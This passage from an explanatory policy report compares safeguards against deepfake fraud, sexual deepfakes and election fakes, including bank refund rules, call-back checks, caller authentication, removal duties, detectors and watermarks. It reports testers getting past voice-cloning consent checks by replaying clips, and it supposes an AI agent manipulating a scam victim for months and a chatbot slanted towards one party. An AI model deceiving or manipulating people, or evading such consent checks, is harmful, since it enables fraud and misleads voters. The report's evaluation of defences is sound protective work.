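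The table gives the step each safeguard would have interrupted. A question mark means it might have helped, or would have helped only in some cases. A dash means it would have made little difference. The entries are judgements based on the published facts, since nobody has tested these safeguards on the cases.

| Safeguard | Arup and Fideuram | Call to Brightwell | Investment ads | Sexual images | Kramer's robocall | Viral election fakes |
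|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back check | belief | belief | – | – | belief? | – |
| Independent second approver | action | – | – | – | – | – |
| Payment hold | action | action? | action? | – | – | – |
| Refund by the bank | – | – | aftermath? | – | – | – |
| Consent check by voice-cloning firm | making? | making? | making? | – | making? | making? |
| Caller authentication | – | delivery? | – | – | delivery | – |
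| Advertiser verification | – | – | delivery | – | – | – |
| Ban on "nudify" tools | – | – | – | making? | – | – |
| Removal duty | – | – | – | aftermath | – | – |
| Detection software | belief? | belief? | delivery? | delivery? | delivery? | belief? |
| Watermark or label | – | – | belief? | – | – | belief? |
| Quick official correction | – | – | belief? | – | belief | belief? |

### Checks before money moves

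In a call-back check, the employee ends the conversation and rings the supposed sender on a number from the company's own directory. The employee doesn't have to judge the voice or the video, so the check works as well against a perfect clone as against a poor one.

The evidence for call-backs comes from cases rather than trials. A call to head office exposed the Arup fraud, and DeStefano learned within minutes that her daughter was safe. The Ferrari executive exposed the fraud by asking a question about a book. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes 391 cases in six months in which fraudsters took over a real WhatsApp account and asked the owner's contacts for money. Victims typically realised they had been scammed only when they checked with the owner. A reply in the same chat would have gone to the fraudster, so a call-back has to use a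 different channel.

Families can also agree on a secret word, as the World Economic Forum article on deepfakes suggests. That would suit a call like Brightwell's, where the supposed daughter had lost her phone. But a sobbing caller can claim to have forgotten the word, and a frightened parent may accept the excuse.

The simplest way to make a second approver independent of the first is to have the second person make the call-back.

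A payment hold delays the first transfer to an unfamiliar account. At Arup, where transfers continued for up to a week, a hold of several days could have saved much of the money. Holds help less in investment scams, because victims such as Beauchamp keep believing the scam for weeks. Singapore's police can therefore restrict the bank account of someone who seems determined to pay a scammer. They had issued 12 such orders by mid-February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Two were extended the maximum five times, which suggests how long a victim's belief can last.

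### Making banks share the loss

Britain has some of the best evidence on refunds. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms there have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, so the rule gave them a new reason to find and close the accounts that fraudsters use.

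Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. It attributes at least part of the fall to the rule because losses fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand. The incentive should produce that pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures also tend to improve without a new rule.

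Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Scams using international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that rise, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier still considers a benefit likely, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly because of AI.

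The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that guaranteed refunds led to reckless behaviour, as critics had predicted they would, though the regulator is describing its own policy. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

Victims recovered 88% of the money lost to scams within the rule's scope, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). Frontier's figure is 65%, up from 54%, for a wider set of scams that includes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, a common route in investment scams. Victims of investment scams also take longest to realise they have been defrauded, so a study of the first year can show little about the scams in which fake celebrities matter most. The rule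 covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, so it wouldn't have helped a company like Arup or a bank like Fideuram.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers some phishing losses but excludes payments that victims intended to make, according to Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud*. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported to Singapore's police in the first half of 2026, so most victims can't rely on the framework.

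Singapore's total scam losses fell by 17.9% from a year earlier, to S$410.6 million, but losses from business email compromise nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, and the number of cases rose from 156 to 262. The police mention "digital manipulation" among the methods but don't say how many cases involved it. However much of this fraud used AI, measures that protect consumers may do little for a finance department.

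In Australia, banks, phone companies and digital platforms will have duties to prevent scams. Most of these duties start on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, so nobody can judge the results yet. Gilbert + Tobin (2026) report penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and a proposal to refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation.

European Union negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, banks that neglect fraud prevention will bear more of the loss, and in some cases platforms will have to repay banks that refunded victims. PwC Legal (2026) describes a right to a refund for impersonation fraud. But Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* explains that this means posing as the customer's own bank or payment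 provider, so a deepfake of a boss or daughter seems not to be covered.

The deal also extends a check that banks already make on instant euro transfers, comparing the account number with the recipient's name. The check catches a fraudster who claims that an account belongs to a known supplier. It is less effective against a fraud like the one at Fideuram, where fraudsters used forged documents to get the victim to pay companies he had never dealt with.

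### Voice-cloning firms, phone companies and advertisers

A voice-cloning firm can require proof that the speaker agreed to the copy. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six firms tested took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required a live recording, but testers got past this by playing a clip from a computer. Descript made the speaker read a specific consent statement, which is harder to fake unless the user first clones the voice with another firm's software.

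Speechify has since added a script for the speaker to read, but law students who tested the service for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) found that the software doesn't check whether the words match. They also uploaded a speech by Joe Biden and had the clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. The complaint is advocacy and covers a single company, but its central test was simple enough for anyone to repeat.

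ElevenLabs says it blocks clones of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. Such a list could have forced Kramer's magician to find another tool. It wouldn't protect a Florida daughter or an Italian lawyer, because no company can list everyone whose relatives or colleagues might send money. A fraudster who fails one firm's consent check can try a laxer firm or run open-source software, so these checks mostly stop casual misuse. They could help investigators if they tied each clone to a paying customer, but Claburn reported that four of the six firms required only a name and an email address to open an account.

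Phone companies can stop deceptive calls before they reach people. In the United States, the carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature with a rating of how sure it is that the caller may use the number displayed. The rating is only as reliable as the carrier's checks, and Lingo gave Kramer's spoofed calls the highest rating. The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices makes such calls easier to punish but doesn't block them. Caller authentication also doesn't cover video meetings, which were used at Arup, or WhatsApp messages, which began the Fideuram fraud.

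Singapore's main retail banks have found a better way to authenticate their calls. When a bank calls a customer, its app shows a notification, so the customer can see whether the caller is genuine. Like a call-back check, this relies on a channel the customer already trusts, but it only covers calls from the bank.

Verifying advertisers can stop investment scams before anyone sees them. Under the EU deal, large platforms may carry advertisements for financial services only from firms authorised to offer them. A platform can check a public register for a firm much more easily than it can tell whether Elon Musk really said something in a video. The check has to match the risk, though. Meta had approved the 63 scam advertisers that Tech Transparency Project found, but under a procedure meant for political advertising.

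Scams on the platforms that Singapore's government designated for special duties in 2024 fell by 36.5% in 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they fell by 14.1%, almost the same as the 14.4% fall in all scams. That comparison gives no sign that the platform duties were the main cause, although scams on those platforms make up much of the total. Abu Hassan (2026) reported in *Singapore Enhances Safeguards Against Online Scams, Compliance By End-Jan 2027* that new codes require platforms to disrupt scams proactively and that platforms must comply by 31 January 2027.

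American rules are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to act against advertising systems that may help impersonation scams spread, according to Newsroom America (2026).

### Removing sexual images

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. A platform must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

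This duty applies when the victim identifies the image and states that it appeared without consent. The law treats a real photograph and a convincing forgery alike, so the platform doesn't have to spot fakes, and better image generators don't weaken the remedy. They could still overwhelm it, because a harasser can replace each removed picture with a slightly different one, which isn't an identical copy.

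So far the FTC has relied on warnings. Around the time the duty took effect, it wrote to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that seemed to have no removal process. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims how to complain if 48 hours pass without a response. It isn't known to have sued a platform under the Act. The Justice Department has gone further against some publishers by seizing websites that carried deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

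Removal comes too late for much of the harm. Elijah Heacock received 150 messages in 20 minutes, and the offender was threatening to share an image rather than posting it on a platform. The Act also exempts email, which extortionists used in the second wave in Singapore. Report Remove fits these threats better because it can block an image before anyone posts it.

Governments can also ban the tools. An EU ban on AI systems for "nudification", and on systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Minnesota has passed a similar ban, and in July Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the tools but argues that Minnesota's law is clearly unconstitutional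 because it is so broad. A narrower ban on offering services that digitally undress real people would be easier to defend. It would still have a good chance of reaching the apps that schoolchildren use, since their operators need ordinary customers and can't hide as easily as a criminal gang.

### Detectors, watermarks and labels

Detection software looks for statistical traces that a generator leaves in sound or pixels. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose, with invented rates, that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. Out of a million calls, it would flag 90 clones and about 10,000 real calls. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Detectors make more sense where fakes are common or a false alarm does little harm,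 such as when a bank can ask a flagged new customer to visit a branch.

They also need constant updating. When detection improved, sellers of software that defeats bank identity checks added new features. The World Economic Forum article recommends asking people to turn their heads on camera, but says attackers are already getting round such tests.

A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to its output and matching software can find later. Provenance data are a signed record attached to a file that lists the tools used to make or edit it. A screenshot or a phone call does not carry this record, and heavy editing can damage the watermark. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks firms to use both methods, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

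Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake within the Act's scope must disclose it, although the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* mentions special treatment for satire and art. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

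These rules work on people who want to obey them, but a fraudster can choose a tool that adds no watermark and a channel that displays no label. Arup's employee joined a video meeting and Brightwell took a phone call, so neither had a file to inspect. If most legitimate AI content carries a label, some people may assume that an unlabeled fake is real.

Watermarks and labels are more useful once a fake is public. A watermark can help fact-checkers quickly establish that a satellite image of a bombed naval base came from a commercial tool, if the image's maker didn't remove the mark. Labels also suit the 2026 campaign ads, whose sponsors were known and could be fined. But in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, even a specific warning removed only part of a deepfake's effect, and a label doesn't help the women whose images Grok altered to undress them.

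### Election laws and quick corrections

About 30 American states require some disclosure on political deepfakes, and a few, including Texas, ban certain deepfakes shortly before an election. California tried to go further in 2024. One law banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and another required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had cloned Kamala Harris's voice for a parody advertisement, sued over both laws, and X and other companies joined the litigation.

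In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He ruled that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He had already blocked most of the ban on distribution in October 2024, writing that it acted "as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In 2025 he ruled that the ban violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech according to its content and reached well beyond the narrow harms that a state may punish.

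The rulings leave room for narrower laws, such as bans on false statements about when or how to vote. These statements are easier to define than "deceptive" portrayals of a candidate, and courts have been more willing to let states punish them. Such a ban would cover messages like Kramer's but not the Talarico ads. It still may not deter someone like Kramer, whom a jury acquitted under existing law.

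Officials and politicians can correct a deepfake quickly without going to court. Slovak police warned the public about the false recording of Šimečka within hours. When a video appeared in which Macri seemed to withdraw his party's candidate, he denied it the same night. These examples don't show how many voters believed the corrections.

Corrections work best on claims that an authority can settle. An election office can confirm a polling date or a list of candidates within minutes, but it can't confirm what a politician discussed in private. Officials can prepare by publicising one website and telephone number before the campaign starts, so that voters can check a claim there as employees do with a call-back check. The former party chair in New Hampshire ended up providing this service when puzzled voters rang her, but they had her number only because Kramer had given it to them.

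### Which harm should come first?

The World Economic Forum article puts harassment and social engineering ahead of election disruption. The Brennan Center expects AI to affect future elections more than it did in 2024 and wants governments and companies to act before deception becomes an "irreversible norm".

The case for putting fraud and sexual abuse first is that the victims are identifiable and some of the remedies already have measurable results. No election safeguard has a figure comparable to the £73 million a year associated with Britain's refund rule, though it is uncertain how much of that the rule caused.

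The case for election defences depends on how likely a deepfake is to decide a national election, which may never have happened. If the chance is one in 1,000 per election, and about 60 national elections take place each year, a deepfake will decide one about every 17 years. If the chance is one in 100, it will happen about every 20 months. The record so far fits both figures, so it would be reckless to give up all protection because 2024 went well.

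Courts rarely annul an election, and a government that wins by deceit can do lasting damage. But harm to individuals can also be permanent, so irreversibility is a weaker argument for putting elections first than it may seem. Nobody can withdraw an image once thousands of people have copied it, and some boys have killed themselves within hours or days of a threat.

Safeguards against targeted fraud and political deepfakes compete for fewer resources than the dispute suggests. Banks pay for call-backs and refunds, while election offices pay for their own hotlines. Larger moderation teams at platforms, which the Brennan Center also recommends, could remove both deepfakes of prime ministers selling cryptocurrency and fake news bulletins about a candidate's withdrawal. The two do compete for legislators' time, police investigators and research funding, and there fraud and sexual abuse have the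 stronger claim because they are harming people now. A modest budget for rapid corrections and tracing illegal calls would still cover the election threats that have a workable remedy.

The Brennan Center's other proposals, such as watermarks and labels on political ads, deserve less priority as protection against a hidden attacker, because a foreign agency planning to tip an election won't label its work. These measures can still make known campaigns more honest.

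### What better AI would change

If live impersonation became cheaper, the first defences to fail would be those that rely on noticing something odd, such as asking unexpected questions to hear how the voice responds. Questions about shared memories would work for longer, though not against an attacker who has read the victim's messages. Calling the person back would still work unless the attacker had also taken over their phone or changed their number in the directory.

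Automation can multiply the number of fraud attempts, so even a good rule will fail more often if people sometimes skip it. Suppose a company's staff follow the call-back rule 99% of the time and believe the caller whenever they skip it. With ten fraudulent requests a year, the company would pay out about once a decade, but with 1,000 it would pay out about ten times a year. Companies can prevent this by building the rule into their payment software, so that nobody can pay a new account until a second employee has recorded a call-back.

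Refund rules should also keep working as scams increase and improve, because a bank has the same reason to block a suspicious account whether a human or an AI persuaded the victim. But the cost could rise sharply, and fraudsters would have more reason to use payment routes the rules don't cover.

Safeguards that leave the final decision to the victim can fail when the scammer has persuaded the victim. Brightwell's callers told her what not to tell her bank, and an AI agent that has chatted with someone for months could prepare them for every question the bank might ask. A call-back doesn't help either, because the victim has only ever known the scammer and would be calling the scammer back. Banks would have to look at the account receiving the money instead, and sometimes refuse a payment that the customer insists on making. Singapore's restriction orders already allow such refusals, though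 they reduce people's control over their own money.

Most election safeguards don't cover political persuasion by chatbot, because there may be no forged clip to label or correct. The EU now requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. A company that slanted its popular chatbot towards one party could still comply, because its users already know they are talking to AI. Outside researchers would be more likely to notice such a slant if they regularly asked the main chatbots the same political questions and published how the answers changed.
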